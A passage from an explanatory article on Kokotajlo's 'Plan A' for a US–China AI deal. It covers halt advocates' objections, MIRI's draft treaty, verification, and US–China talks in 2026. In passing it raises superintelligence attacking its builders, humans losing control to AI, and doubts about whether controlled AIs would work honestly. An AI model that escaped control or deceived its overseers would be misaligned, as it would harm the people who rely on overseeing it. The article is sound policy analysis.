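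Kokotajlo prefers the Second World War to arms control as a precedent for Plan A. America and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, and the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project, but hundreds of officials planned the war together every day. He imagines Plan A as the same kind of constant contact, rather than a treaty that everyone signs before going home. The example is encouraging, but the wartime situation was different in one large way. Neither government had to persuade the other that the common enemy existed, because Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on America.

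He also thinks AI should be easier to limit than nuclear weapons in one way. Superintelligence might attack the country that built it or make it possible for a president to become a dictator. A country's own missiles are very unlikely to attack it, and a president can't easily use them to become one. The leading country in AI therefore has selfish reasons to hold back, but these help only if its leaders believe the risks are real.

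A reader of the launch post made a more awkward objection, arguing that a government that truly believed in superintelligence would never leave it to private companies, and one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. In Plan A, governments believe in superintelligence but still leave the companies private. Plan A could answer that nationalizing a company gains a government much less once the company's research is public and dozens of rivals have caught up. But the government would first have to resist nationalizing while one or two companies were still far ahead.

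### The halt advocates' objection

Some people who want governments to stop superintelligence development object that Plan A only postpones it. One called handing control to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". The authors reply that the date isn't fixed. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040, and Alexander says people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure.

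This reply is less convincing than it sounds, because the team's main reason for moving quickly is that the deal will weaken over time as chips improve, a hidden project makes progress, and governments fall out. Even if the deal allows a pause to continue indefinitely, keeping it going could become very hard, and people might then hand over control because they feared what would happen if they waited.

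Plan S also has a problem with cheating. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips wouldn't gain much because it would be competing against a public frontier that keeps advancing. Under Plan S, where everyone else would have shut down and dismantled the factories, the same project might give its owner an enormous advantage. A larger ban therefore needs better inspections for a longer time.

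The two camps agree on more than you would expect from their arguments. MIRI's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, but let people keep the AI they already have. The halt would also be temporary, lasting until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. MIRI would stop development earlier, before AI came near the level of the best human experts, whereas Plan A uses AI of that level to solve alignment.

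So the dispute is mostly about whether people could control billions of such AIs well enough to get honest work out of them. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, and that fast, trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years. Halt advocates doubt that the AIs could be trusted. Kokotajlo isn't confident either, and when asked for his overall view, he said people are "not going to solve these problems in time".

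### US–China talks in December 2026

The two governments talk about AI, but not yet about anything like Plan A. When President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, AI attracted little attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. By August the two countries had an official AI dialogue, and IFP wanted the US government to use it to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

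On 23 September a congressional hearing considered a binding and verifiable US–China agreement on catastrophic AI risks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, then wrote to the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI about their plans for superintelligence, emergency shutdowns and international verification. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling them that "neither the US nor China wins" if humans lose control. His warning matches the lesson of the race ending, although his committee had heard a lot about winning a year earlier.

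Stan (2026) reported on 3 October, in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, that America would propose a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Amodei had already credited the administration with a hotline for this purpose in September. Either he was describing an earlier stage of the same idea or Bessent wanted to add to it.

A warning system would be useful after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but it wouldn't limit anyone's AI. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Plan A allows three years, until 2029, for a much more intrusive agreement. Even that may be too late, because the team chose the 2029 date in July, and by November they all expected AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If they are right, President Trump, who has refused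 to slow AI development, would make the decision instead of the wiser president in the story.

Work on verification has wider support than the deal itself. RAND, which wants America to secure a geopolitical advantage, also recommends building technology to verify possible agreements (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND reasons that nobody knows which strategy will turn out best, so the government should spend money now to keep its options open. A president who wanted a deal in 2027 would still have to make one before the verification equipment was ready, and might have to start by asking both countries to switch off most of their datacentres.
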